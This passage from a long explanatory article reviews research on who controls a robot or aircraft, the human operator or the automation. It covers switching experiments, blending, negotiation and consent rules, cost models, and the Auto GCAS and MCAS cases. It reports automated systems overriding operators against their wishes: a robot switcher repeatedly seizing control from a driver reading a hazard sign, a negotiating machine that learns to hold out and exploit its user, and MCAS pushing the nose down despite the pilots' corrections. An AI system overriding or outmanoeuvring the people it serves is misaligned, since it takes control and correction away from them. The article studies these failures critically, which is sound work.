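With the published category boundaries, the switching threshold is about 0.074 m/s, barely higher than the old one. The stationary robot in the example would trigger a switch at the 22nd update instead of the 20th. The overlapping categories therefore delayed switching only slightly, and the exception for reversing was probably the more useful change. After every switch, the software restarted its running average and waited a couple of seconds before it could switch again.

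### The simulated robot

Sixteen people, mostly male students in their early twenties, used the new switcher to drive a simulated robot through a maze-like arena and back. In one area, artificial noise in the laser readings made autonomous driving unreliable. In another, an experimenter gave the operator ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and asked whether the shapes were the same. Operators were told to prioritize the cards over driving. Whenever the software changed the level, it sounded an aircraft's engine-failure alarm and a synthetic voice announced the new level.

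Chiou and colleagues compared mixed-initiative control with human-initiative control and with a third mode in which only the software could switch. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels.

| Average per run | Only the operator switches | Both can switch | Only the software switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
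| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Workload score | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Changes of level | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

People finished 44 seconds sooner with mixed initiative than with human-initiative control, and they reported a lower workload. The differences in collisions were not statistically significant.

However, the human-initiative figures came from the same 16 people in an identical arena seven months earlier, so they had more practice by the time they tried the mixed mode. The researchers argue that learning when to switch cannot explain the good results in the third mode, because the operators had no switch to press. That is true, but the operators could still have become better at driving the robot and comparing the shapes.

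The software also did very little in the mixed mode, making only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes in an average run and none for four of the 16 people. One or two interventions may have saved some time when an operator was busy with the cards. The software may also have helped indirectly, because people felt safer looking away. One participant said that if they neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful".

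A later experiment, reported in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019), avoided the seven-month gap. Ten people used human-initiative control and another ten used mixed-initiative control, with five runs each in a new simulated arena. Practice cut average times by about ten seconds in both groups, from 290.8 to 280.1 seconds with human initiative and from 291.5 to 281.6 with mixed initiative. The choice of mode made no significant difference. Chiou and colleagues conclude that learning partly explained the earlier advantage of mixed initiative.

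Times on the fifth run varied so little that even these small groups allow a fairly precise comparison. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from about four seconds faster with mixed initiative to seven seconds slower. But the course left little room for improvement. An experienced operator needed 272 or 273 seconds, only eight or nine fewer than the participants on their last run. By then the software was making 0.6 changes per run, and a switcher that works well should rarely act when a competent driver is on an easy course.

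The best argument for giving the robot this authority is that nobody can press the button if the radio link fails or the operator is injured. Neither experiment tested these less common situations.

### The real robot

In their second experiment, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin had 12 people drive a real robot through a corridor in a university building to three search areas. Each area contained a hazard sign and either a toy meerkat, representing a living victim, or a teddy bear, representing a dead one. After leaving an area, the operator had to mark on a paper floor plan what she had seen and the path the robot had taken. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser, and weak Wi-Fi in one office delayed the operator's commands.

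This time everyone used all the modes in the same experiment, in varying order, so practice could not favour one mode as it had before. The average run took 366.3 seconds with remote driving alone, 327.9 with human-initiative control and 349.5 with mixed initiative. Human-initiative control was significantly faster than remote driving. Mixed initiative did not differ significantly from either, although it averaged 22 seconds slower than human-initiative control. With only 12 people, that gap could reflect a real disadvantage or chance.

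The problem may have been that operators were reacting to the software. Under human-initiative control, where only the operator could switch, there were 9.1 changes of level per run. With mixed initiative there were 15.1, of which the software made only 3.4, so the operators also switched more often themselves. In the simulation, the people who switched most often in one mode also did so in the other (a correlation of 0.85), as if each had a personal style. With the real robot there was no significant correlation, which would make sense if many of the extra switches were such reactions.

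Runs also took longer when the software switched more often, with a correlation of 0.68. With 12 people, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.18 to 0.90, so the strength of the link is very uncertain. It is also unclear whether the interruptions slowed people down or the software intervened more often for people who were already slow. The researchers mention both explanations.

### How a conflict for control develops

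Participants' comments support the first explanation. Many said that they generally trusted the switcher but that it was sometimes intrusive and kept them from driving freely. Some thought it unnecessary because they could easily press the button themselves.

Conflicts over control often began when an operator did something sensible that the software could not recognise. For example, she might set the middle of an office as the destination, then see a hazard sign that she cannot read and drive towards it. The planner's route still leads to the middle of the room, so the error grows even though she is driving well. The switcher changes to autonomous driving, and the robot leaves the sign. She presses the button to take back control and turns towards the sign again. The destination has not changed, so the error grows again, and the switcher can return the robot to autonomous driving as soon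 as its short pause ends.

A similar cycle could start at the doorway that the box had narrowed. Operators who struggled to get through made slow progress, so the switcher handed control to autonomous driving. That was unlikely to help, because the researchers had put the box there to confuse the robot's navigation.

The switcher works only if the operator is willing to give up or accept control when the software switches it, and if the party receiving control can fix the problem. The operator reading the sign was unwilling, for good reason. At the doorway, the robot may have been no better at getting through than she was. In both cases, the switcher measured only how slowly the robot was approaching its destination, which was not enough to determine whether a change of driver would help.

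A longer pause between switches would not have solved the problem, because the researchers found that conflicts developed over several seconds or more, beyond the pause they had built in. A much longer pause would also delay the switcher when an operator really had stopped paying attention. In a university corridor, such a conflict wastes some time and frustrates the operator, but in an aircraft it can be fatal, as when the MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' commands.

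Blending the operator's and robot's commands removes the need to switch control between them, but the two can still work against each other. *SAPS* (2026) compared several ways for a person to correct a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, an AI that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In simulation, people who could take over completely reported a workload 16.8 points lower than with ordinary remote control. A fixed half-and-half blend did not reduce workload, and its average score was 4.1 points higher than remote control's, probably because one task required people to keep moving against the direction the model had chosen. On a real robot, both methods reduced workload, and the takeover method received six of 13 first-place votes, the most of any method. Because the person took over from the machine in that method, the study supports the human's authority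 to override more than the machine's.

### Helping the robot understand what the operator is doing

If the switcher's main weakness is that it cannot recognise what the operator is trying to do, giving it more information about her is an obvious remedy. A follow-up experiment in 2022 tested a successor that used her gaze to help judge whether she was attending to the robot and tried to recognise where she intended to go. It ranked the reasons for switching by how critical each one was.

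Thirteen people used the old and new switchers in a simulated disaster. With the new one, the average number of conflicts for control fell from 9.92 to 4.77, and the average number of collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23. Completion time and workload did not change significantly.

The paper's p-value for collisions, printed as 0.23, is probably missing a zero. The accompanying test statistic, Z = −2.266, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.023, and the abstract describes the reduction in collisions as statistically significant. A p-value of 0.23 would mean that the improvement could easily be chance.

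The improvement is large and supports the explanation that misread intentions cause many of the conflicts. However, operators still had nearly five conflicts on average. Human-initiative control has no such conflicts because the robot cannot take over. The experiment compared the new switcher only with the older one, so it does not show that either is better than leaving the choice to the operator.

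Intent recognition can also help before anyone changes level. *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025) describes a robot that predicts the area its operator is heading for and replans its path accordingly. If a robot inferred that the operator wanted to read the sign, it could drive her there instead of returning to the middle of the room.

The operator's understanding of the robot matters too. For *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021), Chiou, McCabe and colleagues questioned the 20 people in the five-run experiment after every run. In the mixed-initiative group, participants' agreement that they and the robot understood each other's intentions rose from 4.15 to 4.8 on a five-point scale. Those who reported better understanding switched less often (a correlation of −0.66) and finished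 faster (−0.72).

With only ten people in the group, these correlations are uncertain, and people may have felt that they understood the robot because their runs had gone well. The human-initiative group's score also rose, from 4.25 to 4.7, but not significantly. The two increases were not very different, so they are not good evidence that mixed initiative teaches people more.

As further remedies, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin suggested that the switcher could explain its reason for changing the level and could negotiate the change with the operator instead of imposing it.

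### When a switch is worth its cost

A change of control has a cost even if nobody resists it, because the new driver has to work out what is happening. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, include this cost in a method they call Flip-Team. Suppose the machine is in control, and having the human take over would save an amount Δ in future costs. Trying to take over costs her h in attention and effort, and there is a probability p that she actually does so. Her intervention is worthwhile only if

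p × Δ > h, or Δ > h / p

Suppose h is 0.3. If the operator is alert and p is 0.7, taking over is worthwhile when it would save more than 0.43. If she is distracted and p is 0.3, it has to save more than 1. A switcher based only on how badly the robot is doing, like the first one in Birmingham, doesn't account for h or p.

Banik and Hovakimyan compared four strategies in 1,000 simulated descents of a small drone, with one controller standing in for the human and another for the machine. The total penalty combined flying errors with a penalty for switching.

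| Strategy | Total cost | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 |
| Human takes over when the error exceeds a threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 |

The threshold rule did worse than never switching. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches, but Flip-Team switched about twice as often and had the lowest cost, so the timing of switches must have mattered more than their number. The drone started well above its target height, so the error was usually largest at the beginning, when the simulated human was also least likely to respond.

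Flip-Team had a modest advantage of 6% over constant human control and 11% over constant machine control. (The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which do not match its results table.) Flip-Team also had the correct values of h and p for every moment of the flight. On a real mission, the software would have to estimate p from how often the operator had stepped in before, and nobody would know h exactly. No people took part, so the simulation could not show whether a real operator would accept the switches or reverse them.

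### Evidence from the field

Field trials have mostly left the decision to take over with the human. In *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026), one operator supervised five robots looking for rocks and coloured sand in a Swiss quarry, to rehearse prospecting on the Moon. The robots chose their own tasks, but the operator could step in at any time, including by steering a single robot by hand. Some robots could reject remote steering commands that would have walked them into an obstacle, but they did not take over from the operator to pursue a goal of their own.

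The team completed 82.3% of its tasks, although water damage had put one robot out of action. On average, the robots needed manual control for only 8.45% of the mission, but the operator was busy for 78.2% of it: 31.4% driving robots remotely, 19.5% troubleshooting and 27.3% monitoring. One robot, which could not run its autonomous software properly, accounted for more than half of the remote driving. Small demands from each robot can therefore take up most of an operator's time. A robot's own initiative might be most useful in that situation, but Oberacker and colleagues did not test this.

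*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) describes an earlier five-day field exercise with the emergency service of the German nuclear industry. There too, the demands on operators' attention reduced performance more than anything else. Emergency responders are often sceptical of autonomous systems, so the researchers recommended introducing autonomy gradually, with a person still able to drive the robot.

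A person with the final say can still take over at the wrong time. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 search-and-rescue missions in real environments. One operator recalled that the team had sometimes lost confidence in the robots' autonomy and taken over, causing robots to roll over and damaging them. Here people had misjudged the machine, the opposite of the mistake in the Birmingham building. The operators came to trust the robots more after watching them complete similar courses alone.

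Whether the operator or the robot is better at the task can also depend on the conditions. In laboratory tests of a two-armed construction robot, *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) found that full autonomy was the fastest and most accurate mode when the targets and sensors were well calibrated. When the lighting was very poor or objects hid 50–75% of the view, drilling succeeded more often if a person could correct the robot. The system has explicit rules about whose command takes priority, so the operator and robot cannot override each other indefinitely.

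### Who took part

Almost everything known about conflicts over control with these switchers comes from a few dozen people at universities. Eight of the 12 people who drove the real robot had already done the simulation, so the two experiments are less independent than they appear. Most participants in both were young men, and most of those who drove the real robot were used to video games. They had training and a map, and they knew that delays would not endanger real victims.

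Professional rescuers might handle an unexpected switch more calmly than these operators, or they might have less patience with software that interrupted a search. They would probably also explore more than the experiments allowed. The researchers had told operators to stop in the middle of each room, to keep the runs comparable, but some still drove off to look at a sign. In a real collapsed building, looking around is much of the job, so a switcher that misclassifies exploration as poor driving could cause more conflicts there.

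Individual attitudes also matter more in small samples. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) recruited 16 university staff and students to drive a simulated robot that they could switch between remote and autonomous driving. One of them never used the autonomous mode, saying she had "zero trust in any robot system". Under human-initiative control, she could drive the whole way herself. If the robot could also have switched modes, and had been designed on the assumption that she was willing to hand over control, she would have had to take control back every time it intervened.

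## Rules by which human and machine agree on a change of control

That operator would have had to keep taking control back because such a system lets either side override the other. Designers can instead let only the human override, require both sides to agree, or blend the two sides' commands so that neither gives up control completely. Each rule works well for some failures and badly for others.

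| Rule | One side is wrong | One side is silent | One side is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either may override | The other can correct the mistake, but a mistaken side can also undo a good decision | The other can take over | The faster side has control in the meantime |
| Only the human may override | She can correct the machine, but it cannot correct her | Whoever has control keeps it, even a driver who has stopped responding | The machine's mistake lasts until she reacts |
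| Both must agree | Neither can impose a bad change, but either can block a good one | Nothing changes unless a time limit settles the matter | The old arrangement lasts until both have answered |
| Software blends the commands | The mistake has only part of its effect, but so does the correction | The robot follows the other's command at reduced strength | The blend includes outdated commands |

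If the operator faints while driving, the robot can take over at once only if either side may override. But this rule also led to the repeated overrides that Chiou and colleagues observed when an operator left the planned route to read a hazard sign. If the change had needed her consent, she could have refused and carried on. The choice of rule therefore depends on how often each situation is likely to arise and how much harm it would do.

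### Blending the two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, expressed blending in a single formula. At each moment, the user's input specifies where the robot should be next, U. The software predicts what she is trying to do and calculates its own next position, P. The robot then moves to

(1 − α)U + αP

The number α, called the arbitration, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the user has full control, and at 1 the software does. Suppose the user's input would move the robot's hand 4 cm to the left and the software's would move it 2 cm to the right. If α is 0.25, the hand moves 2.5 cm to the left. If α is 0.75, it moves 0.5 cm to the right. If α is two-thirds, it does not move.

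Dragan and Srinivasa proved that the user can always escape such a standstill by trying another movement, except in contrived cases, such as software that exactly cancels every movement she makes. But the proof guarantees only that the hand will move, not that it will move where she wants.

The formula also covers a complete switch of control. For example, if a robot takes over a grasp once its hand is close to the object, α changes from 0 to 1.

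P depends on the software's prediction of what the user is reaching for. The simplest prediction is the nearest object, but the path she has taken so far is often more informative. For each object, Dragan and Srinivasa's method calculates how much worse her path plus the best remaining route is than going there directly. If the difference is 2 units for the near object and 0.5 for the far one, and both were equally likely at the start, the far one is now about 4.5 times as likely (e^1.5).

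They argue that α should depend on the software's confidence in its prediction. One simple measure of confidence rises as the robot approaches the predicted object. For example, if it is zero at 40 cm, it reaches 0.75 at 10 cm. This measure is weak because the robot's hand may pass close to the wrong object on the way to the right one. A safer design would also return full control to the user when her movements fit none of the software's candidate goals.

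For a given level of confidence, a designer can still choose how much the robot helps. "Timid" assistance keeps α small even when the software is confident, and "aggressive" assistance makes it large even when the software is unsure. Dragan and Srinivasa compared the two with eight people, who controlled a robot arm by moving their own and tried to grasp the farther of two objects. Aggressive assistance was preferable on hard tasks, and opinions were split on easy ones. This may explain why users in earlier studies preferred full autonomy for a complex planning problem but manual control for grasping objects. The journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concludes that the right arbitration also depends on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is.

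Blending suits continuous movements, but some choices have no useful midpoint. A car at a junction cannot take the average of a left and a right turn. For such choices, the human and the machine need a way to settle on one option.

### Asking for consent

The simplest way to agree on a change of control is to ask. In traded control, the human and the machine take turns having control. *Addressing agent disagreement in mixed-initiative traded control for confined-space manufacturing* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2017) proposes a consent procedure for this arrangement. In this procedure, according to *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* (Rothfuß, 2022), the human and the robot try to agree within time limits that the designers set by rule of thumb. If they fail, a fallback procedure follows priorities that the designers set in advance for that task.

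Rothfuß also describes a controller by Mercier and colleagues that applies such priorities to separate resources, like a robot's wheels or its position. When the operator and the robot both try to use the same resource, the controller gives it to whichever has priority for that task.

A time limit keeps a silent partner from blocking every change, but the designer has to decide whether silence counts as consent or refusal. If the robot takes over after five seconds without an answer, it can rescue itself when the operator is injured, but it will also take control from an operator who is too absorbed in reading a sign to reply. If silence counts as refusal, the absorbed operator keeps control, but the robot can't take over when the operator is injured. The same choice arose in the Electric Elves when a user did not answer a question about a meeting.

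Language models allow richer exchanges than a yes or no to a fixed question. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MICoBot, a system in which a person and a robot sharing a long physical task can propose, accept or decline requests in ordinary language. MICoBot has to adapt to people whose willingness to help may change during the task.

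A yes-or-no answer does not show how much a change of control matters to each side, so an operator with a slight preference for driving can block a change that is very important to the mission.

### Negotiation by gradual concession

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have developed a procedure that takes the strength of preferences into account. Rothfuss, Schmidt and colleagues describe an early version in *A Concept for Human-Machine Negotiation in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*. It let either side make an offer at any time instead of taking turns, which suits people because they respond irregularly. In *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level*, Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues (2020) added a way for each side to learn from the other's offers.

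In this model, each side assigns a value to every option and begins by asking for its favourite. As the deadline approaches, it lowers the value it is aiming for:

target = value of favourite × (1 − t^(1/ε))

Time t runs from 0 at the first offer to 1 at the deadline. A side with a higher concession rate ε concedes earlier. At any moment, each side offers the least valuable option that still meets its target. It accepts the other side's offer if that offer is worth at least as much to it as its own current offer.

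Rothfuß and colleagues use the example of an automated car approaching a junction. The machine's objective is to reach the destination quickly, while the human wants to avoid delays at the junction. The machine's value for each option is the shortest journey time divided by that option's journey time. The human's value is 1 minus the option's share of the total local delay.

| Option | Time to destination | Local delay | Machine's value | Human's value |
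|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 390 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Straight on | 140 | 0 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Right | 80 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Both sides have a concession rate of 1, so both targets are 1 − t. At the start, the machine proposes turning right and the human proposes going straight on. At t = 0.2, the human's target has fallen to 0.8, so she offers to turn left. The machine declines because a left turn is worth only 0.21 to it. At about t = 0.43, the machine's target reaches 0.57, so it offers to go straight on. She accepts because that was her first choice.

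The human's concession at t = 0.2 helped neither side, because a left turn was the machine's worst option. In the basic model, each side bases its concessions only on its own values.

For a change of control, the two options could be remote and autonomous driving. If both sides concede at the same rate, the side that loses proportionally less by conceding does so first. For example, a robot that values autonomous driving at 1 and remote driving at 0.6 concedes at t = 0.4. An operator who values remote driving at 1 and autonomous driving at 0.2 would hold out until t = 0.8, so she gets to drive.

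This result is sensible if the values are accurate and neither side exploits the procedure. But the learning that Rothfuß and colleagues added could let the machine exploit it. The machine starts with many hypotheses about the human's priorities and concession rate, and rules out those that do not fit her offers. It then adjusts its own concession rate, weighing a better result against a longer negotiation. In one simulation, it became less willing to concede and got the right turn.

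The numbers in the table show how this can happen. If the machine's concession rate were 0.2, it would not offer to go straight on until t = 0.84. The human would have given in earlier, at t = 0.8, and agreed to turn right, which is worth only 0.2 to her. The two sides' values add up to 1.57 for going straight on and 1.2 for turning right, so by this measure the machine's slowness to concede makes the pair worse off.

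A machine that resists its user's choices could still be useful when the user is mistaken. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, designed a robot that uses a model of how people adapt to it. The robot is meant to guide its user to a more effective strategy, sometimes against the user's preference, while keeping the user's trust. This helps only if the robot's strategy really is better, which skill at guiding people does not guarantee.

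### Deadlines and final authority

People may not give way at the steady rate in the example. Rothfuß also modelled disagreement as a war of attrition, in which the cost of holding out rises over time and the first side to reach its limit gives in. In a study of how people made concessions, the cost that best fitted their behaviour rose with time to the power of 1.95 on average, so holding out twice as long cost nearly four times as much. Rothfuß recommends setting the machine's cost at the deadline roughly equal to the difference in value between its best and worst options, so that it neither gives in too easily nor dominates.

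Not every task has a natural deadline for agreement. In *Negotiation-based cooperative planning of local trajectories*, Schneider, Rothfuß and Hohmann adapted the Karlsruhe approach to a robot that accompanies patients to examination rooms. The person and the robot repeatedly negotiate short movements, but a walk down a corridor has no obvious point by which they must agree on the next one.

A deadline does not always produce an agreement either. If the human never answers, the machine can keep lowering its target without learning what she would accept. Rothfuß therefore says that designers must also specify who makes the final decision if the two do not agree. A negotiating system still needs one of the simpler rules as a fallback, and that rule will often apply in an emergency, when there is no time to bargain.

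### What happened when people used these systems

In *A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues (2022) added negotiation to the Birmingham robot's expert-guided switcher and compared it with the original in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The mission gave the operator and the software reasons to disagree. The operator might want to stop and investigate victims along the way, noise disturbed the robot's sensors, and a second task distracted the operator. The researchers measured frustration, completion time, collisions and conflicts over control.

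Rothfuß's dissertation includes this experiment and another in a driving simulator, where people and an automated car chose routes through a grid of streets. Rothfuß calls the results first evidence that machines designed as equal partners do better than designs centred on the human or the machine. The driving experiment is more relevant to the question of who should make the final decision, because it included versions in which the human or the machine led. The robot experiment, like the test of the gaze-based switcher, had no version in which the operator alone decided.

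Another approach keeps the rule that either side may override, but has the software propose changes the operator is more likely to accept. In *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023) tested a switcher that looks ahead instead of waiting for the robot to slow down. It divides the planned route into stretches and checks each for hazards such as rough ground or laser noise. It then compares how well the robot handled those hazards under remote and autonomous driving in earlier simulations, and selects the mode that performed better.

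Fifteen people drove a simulated robot with both the new switcher and the original expert-guided one, and the researchers could use the data from 14 of them. The researchers told participants that neither the driver nor the software had final authority.

| Average per run | Original switcher | Predictive switcher |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Conflicts reported by the operator | 3.9 | 1.7 |
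| Completion time | 170.9 s | 177.8 s |
| Share of the run under manual control | 36% | 45% |
| Response time on a second task | 7.9 s | 10.4 s |

The drop in conflicts is large and appears in both counts, but operators spent more of the run driving and took longer to respond to the second task, which again involved comparing shapes. The difference in completion time could easily be due to chance. Conflicts may also have fallen partly because the software left more of the driving to people, since operators who want to drive have no reason to object.

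Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the new switcher also makes the robot safer. But their measure of the robot's "health", which combines several signs of declining performance, barely changed (from 3.51 to 3.59), and the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers had also given the new switcher an important advantage by programming in the hazards on each stretch, which the operators did not know. On a real mission, the robot would have to recognise rough ground or sensor trouble ahead by itself, and its mistakes could bring back some of the conflicts.

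Nine of the 14 participants preferred the predictive switcher, four had no preference, and one preferred the original because its "silly mistakes" were easier to notice and correct. This last comment is a good reason for caution, since an operator who has learned to accept nearly every change may miss the occasional bad one.

### When an agreed transfer is worth its cost

Reaching agreement takes effort, so it may be better for the human to take over without it. Flip-Team, the switching method by Banik and Hovakimyan described above, also compares these two choices. Under its rules, the machine can take control from the human only if both agree. When the machine has control, the human can regain it by agreement, which always succeeds, or try to override the machine, which succeeds with probability p.

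Suppose the machine has control. As before, the comparison depends on the extra future cost of leaving it there, now called D, and on the human's cost of switching, H. An agreed transfer adds the machine's own cost of switching, A. Relative to having the human in control at no switching cost, the three choices cost:

- Keeping the machine in control: D
- Override: (1 − p)D + H
- Agreed transfer: H + A

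She pays H even if her override fails, and in that case the machine stays in control and D applies as well. With H = 2 and A = 5, the costs are:

| D | Keep the machine | Override, p = 0.5 | Override, p = 0.2 | Agreed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 8.4 | 7 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 11.6 | 7 |

If p is 0.5, keeping the machine in control is best when D is below 4, an override is best between 4 and 10, and an agreed transfer is best above 10. If p is 0.2, an override is never best, and an agreed transfer is best when D is above 7. An override can be the best choice only if p is at least H/(H + A), which is 2/7 (about 0.29) here. The machine's cooperation is therefore most valuable when the stakes are high or when the human is unlikely to manage the takeover alone.

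The model should also make repeated switching less likely than a single threshold would, because it leaves a wide gap between the thresholds for giving control to the human and returning it to the machine. Returning control to the machine requires agreement and reduces the benefit by H + A, so it is worthwhile only if the machine would outperform the human by more than 7. With p at 0.5, whoever has control keeps it as long as the human's advantage is below 4 and the machine's is below 7.

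These figures come from the paper's table of costs, and its printed switching conditions differ slightly from them. Under those conditions, with p at 0.2, agreed transfers would start at D = 6.25, although keeping the machine in control has a lower cost until D reaches 7.

The paper's drone simulation has a similar mismatch. The switching costs were 0.3 for the human and 0.2 for the machine, so an override could be the lowest-cost choice only if p was at least 0.6. For the first nine of the 30 steps, p was 0.3, yet the paper describes the simulated human as trying to override the machine during those steps. The tested policy may therefore not have been the lowest-cost one under the model.

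Banik and Hovakimyan describe p both as the probability that an override succeeds and as the probability that the human tries one. Under the second definition, she incurs H only when she tries, so the expected cost becomes (1 − p)D + pH. This is lower than the cost of leaving the machine in control whenever D is greater than H, whatever p is. In the example, the threshold would then be 2 for both alert and distracted operators.

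Under the proposed method, the software looks at the occasions when the machine had control and had not asked to hand it over, and estimates p as the share in which the human intervened. If she intervened on four of 20 occasions, the estimate is 0.2. But she may have left the machine alone on the other 16 because it was driving well. The software could then treat well-placed trust as inattention and send her unnecessary alerts.

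Flip-Team also assumes that the human and the machine want to minimise the same costs. *Flip Co-op* (2025) describes an earlier version that handles partly different aims, which Banik and Hovakimyan applied to a vehicle following straight and curved paths. In their demonstration *Shared Autonomy*, they propose extending Flip-Team to systems that must learn unknown costs. Both matter when an operator leaves the route to read a sign, because software that counts only progress towards the destination will set D too low.

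## Aircraft that take control and cars that hand it back

An unconscious pilot cannot negotiate over control, so when her jet is seconds from the ground, an automated system can save her only if it is allowed to override her. That authority also allows a system to push a sound aircraft into the sea, as Boeing's MCAS software helped to do in 2018. Automated cars usually have the opposite problem, because the car is already driving and has to return control to a person who may be watching a film.

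### Pulling a fighter jet away from the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is software on the F-16 fighter that steers the jet away from the ground when it is about to crash. Pilots sometimes fly undamaged jets into the ground because they faint in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to such crashes and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

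The software compares the jet's position and motion with a stored map of terrain heights. It repeatedly calculates the path the jet would follow in an escape manoeuvre. When that path would only just clear the ground, the software rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up hard and then returns control to the pilot. She doesn't have to do anything, but she can override the system, as Defence Blog notes.

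Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that pulled up near every hillside would ruin their attacks, and they would soon switch it off. The developers therefore ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The software guards against nuisance activations mainly by acting very late. A pilot who is in control of the situation would normally have pulled up already, so an activation is strong evidence that something is wrong. The Birmingham robot's switcher had much weaker evidence of a problem, because an operator may drive slowly for many good reasons.

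Acting late leaves little margin for error. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the system in September 2014, and the system saved two pilots within four months. In the first case, it pulled a jet out of a steep strafing attack a fraction of a second before impact.

Popular Science describes two later cases in which pilots fainted over a training range in Nevada. The software took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft. They might conceivably have woken without the pull-up, but probably not in time. A jet descending at 200 metres per second would hit the ground from those heights in about four and six seconds, and it needs some of that height to level out.

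Counts of the lives saved vary by source and date. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped create the system, and neither count shows how often it activated unnecessarily. Still, the case for machine override is about as clear as it could be when a pilot is unconscious in a diving jet.

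### How MCAS worked

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push its nose up when it is already high. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to make the aircraft handle like the older models by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

The MCAS software relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If the reading was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS could turn the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees over nearly ten seconds.

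A pilot could stop and reverse this movement with thumb switches on the control column. But if the sensor reading was still high about five seconds after she released the switches, MCAS could start again. Pulling back on the column, which stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. To end the cycle, she had to turn off the electric motor that moved the stabilizer, using two switches on the console between the pilots.

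A pilot could therefore respond to every intervention and still lose control of the aircraft if her corrections were too small. If MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees towards nose-down and she moves it back 2.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer returns to where it was, but she has to keep correcting it. If she moves it back only 1.5 degrees, it ends each cycle one degree further towards nose-down. After four cycles, it is four degrees out of place, and she has to pull much harder on the column to keep the nose up.

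### The crash of Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, investigated the crash and reported in *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that MCAS got its data from a single angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty, and that nobody had told the crew MCAS existed.

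The same sensor had caused similar trouble on the previous flight. That crew, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, turned off the stabilizer motor and flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabilizer by hand. Their entry in the maintenance log was incomplete, so the engineers did not fix the fault before the next flight.

On the final flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A stall warning began to shake the captain's control column at takeoff, and other warnings showed that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. MCAS stopped when they extended the flaps again, but resumed when they retracted them a second time.

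For several minutes, the captain kept the aircraft under control by correcting the stabilizer more than 20 times, while the first officer searched the handbook for a checklist that fit the warnings. Both also had to deal with air traffic control. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose shorter corrections did not fully undo MCAS's adjustments. The aircraft dived into the sea about a minute later.

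The handover between the two pilots may have mattered a great deal. The captain had found a way to hold the aircraft level, but he may not have realised how much his corrections were achieving, and he could hardly explain a system he had never heard of. The first officer therefore took over without knowing that an automated system was counteracting the pilots' inputs.

Investigators of the Lion Air Flight 610 crash listed nine contributing factors and found that the accident would not have happened without their combination (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). The Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* groups these factors under design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

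### Why one override saved pilots and the other did not

Both systems could act against the pilot's wishes, and she could override both. They differed in the evidence they acted on and in what happened after she objected.

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for taking over | The jet will hit the ground unless it turns away now | One sensor reports that the nose is too high |
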